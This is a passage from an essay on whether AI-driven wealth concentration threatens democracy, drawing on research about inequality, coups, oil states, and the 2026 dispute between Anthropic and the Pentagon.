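AI owners in the United States can vote, lobby and fund campaigns, unlike the mill owners of Manchester, who were outsiders. *AI in an Age of Oligarchy* (Krugman 2026) describes the country as already strongly oligarchic. Wealthy people who have this much influence may see little need to attack democracy. In *Why Inequality Does Not Undermine Democracy*, Ansell and Samuels (2018) studied more than 100 countries from 1960 onwards and found that inequality had no effect on the quality of democracy, however they measured either. They suggest that elites usually helped to design their democracies and do well under them.

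AI could raise inequality above any level in those data. Ansell and Samuels note in their earlier paper that no real society has had a Gini coefficient above about 0.7, and that their argument would need changing if one did.

Owners' fears also depend on what they own. Data centres are hard to move, which gives their owners a reason to oppose democracy in Boix's theory, but a reason to want limits on rulers in Ansell and Samuels' theory, because a president could seize the data centres. The theories disagree about whether owners should worry more about voters or about the people already in power, and in 2026 AI companies had trouble with both groups.

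The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic asked to exclude two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* argues that such surveillance violates fundamental rights and that current models are too unreliable for such weapons. The Pentagon said it planned neither use, but would accept only the limits already in law.

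Officials threatened to cancel a contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million and to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law. According to AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026), the law could let the military use the company's products without its approval. When the talks failed, the government instead labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars its products from Defense Department work.

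Anthropic went to court, and judges have disagreed. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, found that the government wanted to make an example of the company for criticizing it. In September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority held that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing authorized work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The dissenting judge said the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case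 Next?*, thought the court probably would.

This is close to what the theory predicts. A rich company that feared the executive turned to the courts and the constitution for protection. Its stated reasons were about the public's rights and safety, though the theory doesn't require such reasons.

Owners who are on good terms with the government probably care less about such limits. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, worked inside the Trump administration in early 2025, and in February 2026 xAI accepted the "all lawful uses" terms that Anthropic refused. We can't tell from one case whether his influence explains the decision. Some wealthy technologists also talk of bypassing politics. *When We Are No Longer Needed* (von Knebel, 2025) quotes the investor Peter Thiel calling technology an "incredible alternative to politics", but such a remark is weak evidence of what anyone would do.

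### What the election money was for

AI companies and their investors also spent heavily on the 2026 midterm elections, mostly through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums. These committees spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

Leading the Future, the largest network, supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its main donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on the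 condition that the money not be spent on elections.

Neither programme is mainly about restraining rulers. Leading the Future wants to limit what governments can do to AI companies, which is the kind of protection a rising group would seek. But overriding state laws would also mean the companies had to influence one government instead of fifty. Public First's donors are asking for more regulation of their own industry, which a theory based on protecting assets doesn't easily explain. The donors may be worried about AI, or may expect the rules to cost their competitors more.

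The networks got little for their money. Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law who was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost to another candidate who had campaigned on AI safety. In November, most Republicans backed by either network lost, and voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures.

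So AI owners can't yet rely on controlling elections. By Ansell and Samuels' logic, that should keep them interested in courts and constitutional rights. But results like the data centre votes also give them a reason to fear voters, which could push them towards a president who promises to overrule local opposition.

### Could rival owners keep each other in check?

Several AI companies of similar strength might support limits on power because each fears that a competitor will capture the government. Suppose three owners each hold 20 percent of all wealth and the public holds the other 40 percent. Suppose also that an attempt to seize everything destroys a tenth of all wealth, and that an owner who fails loses their whole share. If owners value every dollar equally, an attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 22 percent (20 divided by 90). Two strong rivals ready to resist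 could keep the chance below that.

Rivalry protects the public much less if the three act together. If they took the public's share and split what remained, each would have 30 percent of the original total instead of 20. Their main obstacle would be distrust, since any of them might later turn on the other two.

In the Pentagon dispute, rivals helped each other to a limited extent. OPB's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke against using the Defense Production Act on AI companies. The Decoder's *Microsoft and rival AI researchers unite to back Anthropic* reports that Microsoft filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court, as did 37 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Microsoft did so because its own military products depended on Anthropic's.

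Yet OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* says the contract has better safeguards than Anthropic's original one and that OpenAI told the government Anthropic should not be designated a risk. Altman also asked the Pentagon to offer every company the same terms. Whatever its merits, the contract made Anthropic easier to replace. A competitor gives up little by filing a legal brief, but refusing a contract means losing money and influence to whoever accepts it. A government that also held shares in some of these companies could divide them even more easily.

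Rich people who can leave an autocracy may not fight for reform at all. Ansell points out that they can buy homes and move money abroad, which makes them less eager for reform at home, though it also leaves their rulers with less to seize.

### Limits that protect only the people who win them

Even when a rising group wins limits on power, other people may gain little. In Ansell and Samuels' data, high income inequality made autocracies much more likely to become partial democracies, but only slightly more likely to become full ones. After Britain extended the vote in 1832, the new middle-class voters got representation in Parliament and later cheaper grain, while spending on poor relief fell.

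Some limits on government protect more people than the group that won them. Ansell argues that poor people also benefit when rulers lose the power to tax arbitrarily, because autocracies have often relied on regressive taxes, such as those on salt. A ruling against government retaliation could protect a newspaper or a trade union as well as an AI company. But a win for Anthropic would protect a company's right to refuse to help with mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. It would not itself ban either, and another company could agree to help.

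Wider ownership might bring more people inside these limits. Ansell and Samuels expect that as more citizens acquire assets, more will want protection from a government that might take those assets. That is a reason to give people shares and not only payments. But the bourgeoisie in their model won concessions because its wealth also made it a dangerous opponent. A million people with a few shares each would have the same reason to want protection, but they could defend their shares only if they were able to act together.

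## Does shared prosperity make coups less likely?

Small shareholders would have less need to defend themselves if prosperity discouraged people from seizing power. People who hope for this often conflate three claims: that rich countries have fewer coups, that economic growth prevents coups, and that equality prevents them. But AI could double national income while nearly all the gain went to a few owners. The country would then be richer and growing fast, but much less equal.

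### Are rich countries safer?

*Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power* (Londregan and Poole, 1990) covers 121 countries from 1950 to 1982 and finds that coups were more likely to topple governments in poor countries. Because coups might also cause poverty, Londregan and Poole estimated both effects together. They found little sign that coups slowed growth. But one coup made further coups more likely, so a poor country could get stuck in a "coup trap".

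The Globalist reports that in a classic study, apparently this one, each doubling of income per head cut the probability of a successful coup by 40 to 70 percent, depending on the region. If a country with an income of $1,000 per head had a 5 percent chance of a successful coup each year, three doublings, to $8,000, would reduce that risk to between 0.1 and 1.1 percent. A fourth doubling would remove less than half a percentage point. In a country that is already rich, the ordinary risk of a coup would be so low that AI could reduce it only slightly.

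The political scientist Adam Przeworski and his colleagues argued that democracies with incomes above about $6,000 per head, roughly Argentina's level in 1975, never collapse, as Ansell and Samuels recount in *Inequality and Democratic Survival* (2015). In Przeworski's model, a party of the rich and a party of the poor compete in elections, and the loser can accept the result or rebel. For democracy to survive, the winner has to set taxes that the loser would rather accept than fight over. The range of such taxes widens as a country gets richer, because the losers keep enough to live well and extra income matters less to them. Przeworski admitted that the results would look the same if people preferred democracy and became more able to act on that preference as they got richer.

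Boix reports a similar pattern over a longer period. Of 69 democratic breakdowns between 1800 and 2007, half happened in countries with incomes below $2,500 per head (in 1996 dollars) and a third in countries with incomes between $2,500 and $5,000. None happened above $10,000.

Most military coups since then fit the pattern. Soldiers overthrew elected governments in Mali in 2012 and 2020, Myanmar in 2021 and Niger in 2023, all poor countries. Thailand, which had a coup in 2014, was richer and close to Boix's threshold. Hungary, however, had an income per person well above $10,000 when the V-Dem project stopped classing it as a democracy in 2020, after a decade under an elected prime minister, Viktor Orbán. Other researchers still counted it as a democracy that year, so whether it is an exception depends on how democracy is defined.

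Even a record with no breakdowns would leave some doubt. If democracies with incomes above $10,000 each had a 0.3 percent risk of breaking down every year, there would still be a 5 percent chance of seeing no breakdowns in 1,000 country-years. Among 30 rich democracies, that risk would mean about one breakdown every eleven years.

Acemoglu and Robinson have argued that the link between income and regime change is spurious, meaning that some other difference between countries explains both. Ansell and Samuels suggest that this difference could be the strength of the landed elite. They find that the income above which democracies survive is much lower in countries where land is more equally divided. If they are right, making a country richer without weakening the group most hostile to democracy might do little to protect its democracy.

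### Does growth prevent coups?

In *Citizens, Autocrats, and Plotters*, Galetovic and Sanhueza (2000) found that a recession in the previous year raised the probability of a coup attempt in autocracies by 47 percent on average, so a risk of 5 percent would rise to a little over 7 percent. A country's level of income had only a weak effect. In their model, the public cannot see whether a ruler's policies are good and judges them by how the economy is doing, so a slump gives plotters an opportunity.

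Researchers have proposed so many causes of coups that someone could find support for almost any of them by choosing the right control variables. Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016) addressed this in *When to Expect a Coup D’État?* with extreme bounds analysis, which tests whether a result holds when the other variables in the model change. They used monthly data on 164 countries from 1952 to 2011, with 465 coup attempts, about half of them successful.

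Every model included the most popular explanations for coups, such as income, growth, democracy and earlier coups. The study tested each of 59 other factors alongside every possible combination of up to three of the rest. It called a factor robust if at least 90 percent of the combined distribution of its estimates fell on one side of zero. The study ran more than three million regressions, some comparing countries within the same region and some comparing each country with itself over time.

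| Factor | Significant in models comparing countries in a region | Significant in models comparing a country with itself | Robust in both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | 79% | 69% | Yes |
| Income per head | 22% | 38% | No |
| Income inequality | 7% | 13% | No |
| Government crises | 98% | 97% | Yes |
| Political purges | 76% | 83% | Yes |
| Secure property rights | 68% | 83% | Yes |
| Splitting the military into rival forces | 1% | 26% | No |

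Slower economic growth was reliably associated with coup attempts, but income was not. In the models comparing countries within a region, growth that was 5 percentage points slower went with an increase of about 0.9 percentage points in the yearly chance of a coup attempt. That is a moderate effect, since the average risk in the data was roughly 5 percent a year. A single government crisis was associated with a much larger increase.

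Londregan and Poole had found nearly the opposite, that income had a clear effect and growth did not. But they counted governments that fell, whereas Gassebner and colleagues also counted failed attempts. Prosperity might therefore help a government survive a coup attempt more than it discourages people from making one. In Africa, where low incomes and slow growth often go together, Collier and Hoeffler (2005) found that both made coups more likely.

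Gassebner and colleagues warn that their results are correlations, and that a factor can fail their test and still matter. A looming coup could, for example, frighten investors and slow the economy. Kim (2016), whose study they summarise, used a statistical method designed to handle this kind of reverse causation and still found that growth reduced the risk of coups in 148 countries. That makes the claim about growth more believable than the other two, at least for the kinds of coups people have attempted so far.

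But these data measure average growth, so a country where AI doubled output while most people's wages fell would count as growing quickly. If growth protects governments because contented people won't accept a new ruler, such a country might get little benefit from it. The growth also has to continue to protect the government, so one that had come to rely on an AI boom for its stability would be in danger when the boom ended.

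### Does equality prevent coups?

The evidence on equality is the most disputed of the three. Gassebner and colleagues found no robust link between income inequality and coups, and Collier and Hoeffler found none in Africa. Slater and colleagues found fewer coups where taxes were more redistributive, which counts against the idea that elites stage coups to avoid such taxes.

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from the political scientist Christian Houle. His 2016 study of 128 countries from 1960 to 2008, as summarised by Gassebner and colleagues, found that coups were more common where inequality between classes was greater. This held for three measures: inequality in after-tax income, the share of income going to the very richest, and the share of manufacturing output going to owners of capital. Automation would raise the last of these most directly.

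How inequality is divided between and within ethnic groups may matter more than a country's total inequality. Houle (2015), in *Ethnic Inequality and the Dismantling of Democracy*, followed 241 ethnic groups in 71 democracies between 1960 and 2007. Houle measured how far each group's average income or wealth was above or below the national average, and how unequal the group's own members were. In poorer countries, where cash income is a bad guide to living standards, Houle used surveys that recorded whether people had things like a refrigerator, a radio or a car.

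Houle found that in groups whose members were fairly equal, a large increase (one standard deviation) in the gap between the group and the rest of the country raised the yearly chance that the group would start a democratic breakdown from 0.044 to 0.66 percent. In groups whose members were very unequal, the same increase lowered the chance from 0.106 to 0.027 percent. When Houle ignored inequality within groups, this gap had no visible effect.

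Houle argues that coup leaders need their own ethnic group's support after taking power. They can easily satisfy the group if its members have similar incomes and so want similar policies. When the group contains both rich and poor, its leaders have to compromise with members who want different policies, so they gain less from a coup. Ethnic ties also make supporters easier to find and less likely to defect. In Sierra Leone in 1967, a party dominated by the Mende lost an election to a party backed by northern groups. Mende-led officers removed the new government within hours.

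The main weakness is the data on inequality. Most of the surveys date from after 1980, so Houle had to apply their results to earlier decades, assuming that inequality changes slowly. If it does, it also can't explain why a coup happened in one year and not another. Houle calls ethnic inequality a structural cause, which usually needs a more immediate trigger.

An equal dividend paid from AI profits would narrow income gaps both between groups and within them. In Houle's results, a smaller gap between groups makes a coup less likely, but smaller gaps within groups could make any remaining gap between them more likely to lead to one. Payments that favoured a ruler's own region or ethnic group would be riskier still.

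### When the threat is an elected leader

None of this research on coups covers elected presidents who gradually weaken the courts. Rau and Stokes (2024), in *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century*, studied this danger in 92 democracies from 1995 to 2020. They counted a country as eroding if experts judged that its government had become less answerable to voters and civil society, and also to other institutions such as courts and parliament. They found 23 periods of erosion in 22 countries, lasting nine years on average.

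Inequality was one of the best predictors of democratic erosion. A country as equal as Sweden had a 4 percent chance of being in a period of erosion in any given year. The chance was 8.4 percent at the American level of inequality and 31 percent at South Africa's. These figures count every year of a long decline, so the chance of a new decline beginning in a given year is much lower.

National income predicted erosion less reliably than inequality did. For a typical country, moving from the middle of the inequality ranking to the top quarter raised the risk more than twice as much as a comparable fall in the income ranking. Older democracies were not detectably safer. The income finding seems to conflict with evidence, cited by Boix, that high incomes cancel the effect of inequality on democratic survival. Both could be true if wealth stops a democracy from collapsing completely but not from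 eroding. Of the eroding democracies Rau and Stokes studied, only Venezuela had become an autocracy by 2020, according to the dataset they used.

The estimates give a rough idea of how much sharing AI wealth could reduce the risk of erosion. Suppose AI added 45 percent to American national income. If everyone received an equal share of the gain, income inequality would fall to about Sweden's level and the estimated risk would roughly halve. If the whole gain went to a handful of people, inequality would approach South Africa's and the risk would rise to about 25 percent. The estimates are based on a correlation, so these figures hold only if inequality causes erosion and if a sudden change in inequality has the same effect as differences that developed over generations.

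Some of the evidence suggests that inequality contributes to democratic erosion. Rau and Stokes obtained similar results in more than 100 models, including one that used only changes within each country. Erosion also doesn't seem to raise inequality in general, since incomes became more equal under Evo Morales in Bolivia and Rafael Correa in Ecuador, who both weakened democracy. But 22 countries is a small number, and critics have questioned how well expert ratings track changes in democracy. Ansell and Samuels also found no clear effect of income inequality on whether democracies survived between 1820 and 1992, although they studied outright collapse, not gradual erosion.

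If inequality erodes democracy, it probably does so through voters. People who feel left behind lose confidence in courts and parliaments, and a leader can tell them that these institutions are already corrupt, so attacking them does little harm. Inequality also deepens hostility between parties, which makes voters more willing to forgive abuses by their own side. Sharing could reduce that resentment and make such leaders harder to elect. But leaders can also create resentment, as Morales and Correa did, so a government that shares generously isn't necessarily safe.

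### What plotters want

All these studies compare countries, so they can't show how an individual officer would respond to a higher income. The earlier recruitment calculation suggested that a secure income makes most people harder to tempt, but it applies less to an officer who expects to lose their career, or worse, if the government stays in power.

Purges were among the most robust predictors of coups in Gassebner and colleagues' analysis, which fits this kind of grievance. A dividend would do little to placate a general who is about to be dismissed. However, rulers may also purge people because they have heard of a plot, in which case the threat of a coup came before the purge. Neither military spending per soldier nor growth in the defence budget, which are more direct measures of the military's interests, was a robust predictor.

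Gassebner and colleagues found more coups against governments that torture or execute their enemies, although one might expect fear of punishment to discourage plotters. A cruel government may give the people around it a stronger reason to remove it, or it may be cruel because it already expects a coup. Either way, the result does not support the idea that harsh punishment keeps rulers safe.

Sharing with insiders may also matter more than sharing with the public. Casper (2015), another study that Gassebner and colleagues summarise, found a higher risk of coups in countries under International Monetary Fund (IMF) programmes. These programmes limit spending, and Casper argues that governments then have less to hand out to the elite. This evidence is weak, because IMF programmes were not a robust predictor in the larger analysis. But it raises the possibility that a government could make itself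 less safe by moving money from generals to the public.

### If a coup needs only a few people

Houle notes that coups seldom involve long fighting, so unlike civil wars they don't need large forces or much money. Yet wealthy countries have had very few of them. A plausible reason is that even a small group of plotters has to persuade other soldiers to stand aside, and then find officials and a public willing to accept the new government. Growth could make all of these people less willing to cooperate.

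Suppose instead that ten people control AI systems that can guard buildings, run ministries and break up protests. They would not need the cooperation of military officers, whose choices shaped the record of coups from 1950 onwards. The link between growth and coups would be a poor guide to this case, because it may depend on how soldiers and the public behave in a slump. Boix's safe level of income would be an equally poor guide if it reflects how hard it is to govern a rich society without its consent.

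Przeworski's reasoning applies better to AI, because it concerns the people who would gain most from a seizure. Owners and politicians who are already very rich might still accept an election defeat rather than risk what they have. But that restraint depends on the risk of failure, so it would weaken if AI made a seizure nearly certain to succeed.

The evidence on elected leaders is also still relevant as long as elections decide who controls the government's AI. A more equal society may be less likely to elect someone who wants to use that AI to stay in power. But once such a leader is in office and the AI obeys, voters who change their minds may have no way to remove them.

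## What happens when rulers no longer need workers, soldiers or taxpayers?

People can influence a government without voting. They can strike, withhold taxes, avoid military service, disobey orders or revolt. Each of these works because rulers need something people can refuse to give. Under full automation, machines can do nearly all work, including policing and war, more cheaply than people, so a ruler might need nothing from most of the population.

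In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) distinguish deliberate ways of steering institutions, such as voting, from the influence people have because institutions can't run without them. They argue that this dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. If it disappeared, people could keep the vote and still lose most of their influence.

### What people can withhold

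A strike gives workers power because it can cost an employer, or a whole country, more than the concession they want. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, an essay by the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025), argues that owners of capital have always needed workers, which gave them a reason to support public schools and health care. Earlier machines mostly replaced physical labor, and the workers they displaced could move into jobs that needed more thought. AI competes for those jobs too, so displaced workers may have no better jobs to move into.

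The amount of work people do is a poor guide to the harm a strike can cause. If machines did 95 percent of all work but couldn't repair a power station, a few thousand technicians could stop almost everything by striking. They would keep that leverage until machines could replace them. Most other people would lose theirs much sooner, because they would have no essential work to withhold.

Taxpayers have influence because a government that depends on their earnings wants them to be productive and cooperative. In their essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that general AI would remove this motive. A state that depended on taxes from AI companies would gain nothing by training workers nobody would hire. They suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5 percent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group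 of mostly rich countries. By comparison, oil provides about 30 percent of state revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia.

Carvalho expects governments to struggle for money. Income tax revenue would fall just as more people needed support, and AI companies could move profits to tax havens. A rich family might even stop trading with other people. If it converted its car factory to make robots that grew its food and ran its household, there would be no sales or wages to tax. A government short of money would have to bargain with the AI companies, which would gain a say in how it spent their taxes. Ordinary taxpayers lose influence in both accounts, but Carvalho expects much of that influence to pass to the companies.

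Military service also gave people leverage. According to *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026), a review of research on why democracy arose and lasted, governments that wanted mass armies had to ask ordinary people to risk their lives, and could credibly offer them the vote in return. Most European countries introduced universal suffrage around the time of major wars. But wars also topple governments and strengthen labour movements, so the timing alone doesn't prove that soldiers won the vote by fighting. If they did, autonomous weapons would remove that leverage.

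Soldiers and officials can also refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues add that security forces restrain a government even when they obey it, because a government that badly mistreats the communities its soldiers come from may lose their loyalty. Civil servants also have power because they decide how strictly to apply a rule. AI systems could replace both groups. They might also draft and interpret laws too complicated for anyone to challenge without AI help.

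Revolt has been the last resort against rulers. Carvalho expects AI to make it harder, first through surveillance and later through robots, and less appealing, by giving people absorbing virtual worlds. The best evidence on surveillance comes from China. Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman (2023), whose work Carvalho summarises, found that local governments responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition technology, that these purchases quelled unrest, and that China exports the technology to many countries, especially autocracies and weak democracies. But cameras only identify protesters, and police still have to arrest them, so the Chinese evidence concerns AI that makes human police more effective rather than AI that replaces them.

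Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main reason for democracy, partly because countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. Libyans owned 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007, yet rebels still needed NATO air power to remove Muammar Gaddafi. But gun ownership is a weak test, because the riots and strikes that frightened nineteenth-century governments worked mainly by disrupting cities and straining soldiers' loyalty. Von Knebel also notes that autonomous weapons may spread to groups outside government within two decades. That could make rulers fear revolt again, but would also arm terrorists.

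### Who would be in control?

These writers agree that people would lose leverage, but they disagree about who would gain it. Carvalho describes a worst case in which a small elite of AI owners and officials no longer needs anyone else. Even feudal lords depended on peasants for food and on stewards and blacksmiths to run their estates. An elite served by machines could live apart from everyone else, with no reason to fund pensions, schools or a universal basic income. Carvalho thinks this could happen even if AI were cheap and many companies sold it, because the danger comes from replacing people as well as from monopoly.

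Drago and Laine present a similar outcome as the default if governments and companies follow their incentives. They expect power to stay divided among several states and companies, but they don't find this reassuring, because a country that taxed its AI industry to support its people might fall behind one that spent everything on more AI.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario in which nobody has to seize power or even want it. Companies and governments hand decisions to AI systems because their competitors do, until even powerful people can no longer steer the result. A government that sincerely wanted to share wealth might then be unable to, unlike Carvalho's elite, which could share it but has no reason to.

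Von Knebel looks at competition between political systems. Democracies have tended to win their wars and may have been better at innovation, while central planners struggled to process enough information to run an economy. AI could help autocracies fight wars, innovate and plan their economies. Von Knebel suggests that the most stable governments might resemble the Gulf monarchies, which provide enough services to keep some popular support.

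AI could also leave governments too weak. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) warn of a "despotic Leviathan" that can watch and control everyone, but also of an "absent Leviathan" that loses its authority to private groups with powerful AI. In the second case, even if citizens persuaded their government to share AI wealth, it might be unable to collect the money.

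### Would an elite still grant the vote?

In the earlier franchise example, a revolt destroys half of all income but still raises each citizen's income from 44.4 to 55.6, so the elite has to respond to the threat.

If armed machines meant that a revolt would destroy more than 60 percent of all income, which is the elite's share, rebels could never gain from it. The elite could then keep power without granting the vote, paying anyone or even using force.

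That result assumes that citizens still earn 40 percent of all income. Full automation would take away most of their earnings, and people with little to lose will accept worse odds. The model also assumes that revolts always succeed. If a failed revolt would instead leave citizens with nothing, and a successful one would still destroy half of all income, citizens who earn 44.4 will revolt only if their chance of success is above 80 percent. If the elite earns 95 percent of all income, each citizen has only 5.6 and will revolt if the chance is above 10 percent. An elite with moderately good machines might therefore face more danger than before, and could ignore a destitute population only if its machines were nearly unbeatable.

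The vote might not protect people who already have it either, because it binds the elite only while overturning it is costly.

Suppose the elite can stage a coup at any time, and the coup would be permanent because citizens could never revolt again. With the discount factor β at 0.9, as before, saving a given amount every period is worth ten times that amount today. So voters can avoid a coup only if democracy costs each member of the elite less per period than a tenth of the one-off cost of a coup.

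| What a coup would cost each member of the elite | Highest tax rate that avoids a coup | What each citizen gains per period |
|---|---|---|
| So much that no coup ever pays | 56% (the rate voters prefer) | 15.4 |
| Half of one period's income | 6% | 3.1 |
| A twentieth of one period's income | 0.6% | 0.3 |
| Nothing | 0% | 0 |

Citizens could still hold elections in all four cases, but in the fourth they could vote only for policies that left the elite no worse off.

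People who see this coming will value the vote less today. Suppose citizens who can still revolt are offered democracy, which is worth 59.9 to them if it lasts, but in each later period there is some chance that new technology will let the elite end democracy for good, leaving citizens with their own 44.4. If that chance is above about 4 percent per period, the vote is worth less to them than the 55.6 they could get by revolting now. An elite that wanted peace would then have to offer something harder to take back than the vote, or rely on force.

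### A ruler with five supporters

Selectorate theory gives a similarly bleak result. In the earlier example, a leader with revenue of 1,000 and 500 supporters could please them equally with cash or with a public good worth 2 to everyone. A ruler who needed only five supporters could pay each of them 200, so they would prefer the public good only if it were more than a hundred times as valuable.

How much the ruler can keep depends on how many other people could do the supporters' jobs. If all rewards are cash and β is 0.9, the theory's condition for loyalty gives these results:

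| People who could fill the five posts | Share of revenue the ruler must pay them |
|---|---|
| 5 | 100% |
| 6 | 40% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 10% |

If only five engineers in the country can maintain the ruler's AI systems, they can demand everything. A challenger would need the same five, so they could trust a challenger's promise to keep paying them. If there were one possible replacement, they would have reason to doubt that promise and could demand only 40 percent as much. If an AI system could do all five jobs, the ruler wouldn't have to pay anyone.

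A few people could therefore hold enormous power in a nearly automated state. They might use it to protect everyone else, for example by refusing to work for a ruler who cancelled elections, but in the model they have no reason to. Sharing wealth with the public would do little to persuade them, because a ruler with the revenue of an automated economy could easily pay just five people more than any ordinary dividend would.

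### What oil does to democracy

Oil states provide a partial test of these arguments because their rulers already depend less on taxpayers. They are examples of rentier states, which get their income from sources such as oil rather than from taxing their people's work.

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) compared 113 countries' scores on a democracy scale from 0 to 10 between 1971 and 1997 with how much they had relied on oil exports five years earlier, allowing for income, religion, previous scores and other differences. A country as dependent on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait was in 1995 would score about 1.5 points lower as a result. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but farm exports did not. This makes sense if the problem is easy revenue, since farming employs many people and brings the state less money.

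Ross found some support for three explanations: oil revenue lets governments keep taxes low and buy support, it pays for stronger security forces, and it brings growth without the educated, specialised workforce that usually accompanies growth. AI could have all three effects.

The estimated damage to democracy was greatest in poor countries. In a country of 20 million people with an average income of $800, a new oil field producing $10 billion a year would lower the democracy score by 0.93 points. If the average income were $8,000, the drop would be 0.16 points. Large discoveries had no visible effect in rich democracies such as Norway and Britain.

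But countries with oil may differ from other countries in ways that have nothing to do with oil. Ross mentions in a footnote that oil's effect was no longer significant when he compared each country only with itself over time. Haber and Menaldo took up this problem in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), using data going back to 1800. They found no general tendency for countries to become less democratic as they relied more on natural resources.

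Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that most of those years provide little evidence about oil states. No country produced much oil per person before 1918, and until the 1970s a few foreign companies took most of the profits from developing countries' oil. Governments then nationalised the industry or negotiated better contracts. Using Haber and Menaldo's data, Andersen and Ross found that countries with and without significant oil production became democratic at almost the same rate between 1940 and 1980. After 1980, countries without significant oil production became democratic at more than twice the rate of those with it.

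If they are right, the danger depends on who receives the money. If private companies kept the AI profits, the government would not become a rentier, although the companies could become very powerful. A government that taxed or nationalised those companies to share their profits would look much more like an oil state after 1980. Kulveit and colleagues similarly warn that redistribution might protect people from losing their wages, but would also make them depend on a state that no longer needed them.

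Researchers still disagree about whether oil hinders democracy. In *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent found no robust long-run effect on three measures of democracy. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner point out that oil revenue arguably financed decades of democracy in Venezuela, and that Indonesia and Mexico became democratic despite being major producers. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* describes research by Thad Dunning, who found that oil-rich countries in Latin America have on average been more democratic than their neighbours.

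The best-supported claim is the narrower one that oil helps existing dictatorships survive. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, calls the evidence for this robust. Caselli and Tesei (2011), in *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability*, similarly found that sudden resource income made autocracies more autocratic but had no effect on democracies.

Dictators with oil can treat their people very differently. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, cited by Drago and Laine, compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which were both desperately poor in the 1970s and later had similar resource income per person. Deaths of young children per thousand births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that oil-rich rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's did.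 This suggests that a ruler who doesn't need taxpayers may still look after people out of fear. If AI removed that fear too, an automated state might have less reason to look after its people.

### Why Norway is not enough

Norway is the usual hopeful example. It has become one of the world's richest countries and has saved much of its oil money in a public fund worth more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine attribute this to good institutions that existed before the country found oil. Norway had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with little corruption, working courts and a critical press.

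Drago and Laine contrast Norway with the Democratic Republic of Congo, where nearly three quarters of people live in extreme poverty despite vast mineral wealth. A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected in a comment that the two countries differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove that institutions made the difference. That criticism is fair, but Drago and Laine also cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic did not. Together with Caselli and Tesei's results, this is reasonable evidence that an established democracy can survive a large new source of revenue.

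Norway's experience is much weaker evidence that democracy could survive full automation. Most of the state's revenue still comes from sources other than oil. Norwegians run the oil industry, pay taxes, staff the government and serve in the army. A prime minister who cancelled elections would need many of these people to cooperate. Oil made the government less dependent on taxpayers but barely reduced citizens' other forms of leverage.

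### What might keep rulers dependent on people?

Some jobs may resist automation for a long time. Drago and Laine expect a shortage of capable robots to slow the transformation of the physical world, and von Knebel notes that countries still compete for the engineers who build AI. Such delays would give people more time to win lasting protections. But the remaining jobs would protect most people only if there were many of them, or if the workers who held them were willing to use their position to help others.

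Competition within the elite might help too. Saint-Paul (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*, notes that some business owners need customers with money. In the model, each owner controls the technology for mass-producing one good, and people buy necessities first and luxuries as their income allows. AI makes skilled workers unnecessary, so everyone earns the same low wage and producers of luxuries lose their customers.

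For example, suppose each good sells for 1 and costs 0.5 to make, and everyone earns 10. People can afford only the ten most basic goods, so the producer of the twelfth sells nothing. A one-third tax on profits would give everyone an extra 2, enough to buy two more goods. The producer of the twelfth good would therefore support the tax, while the producer of the fifth, who already sells to everyone, would only lose money.

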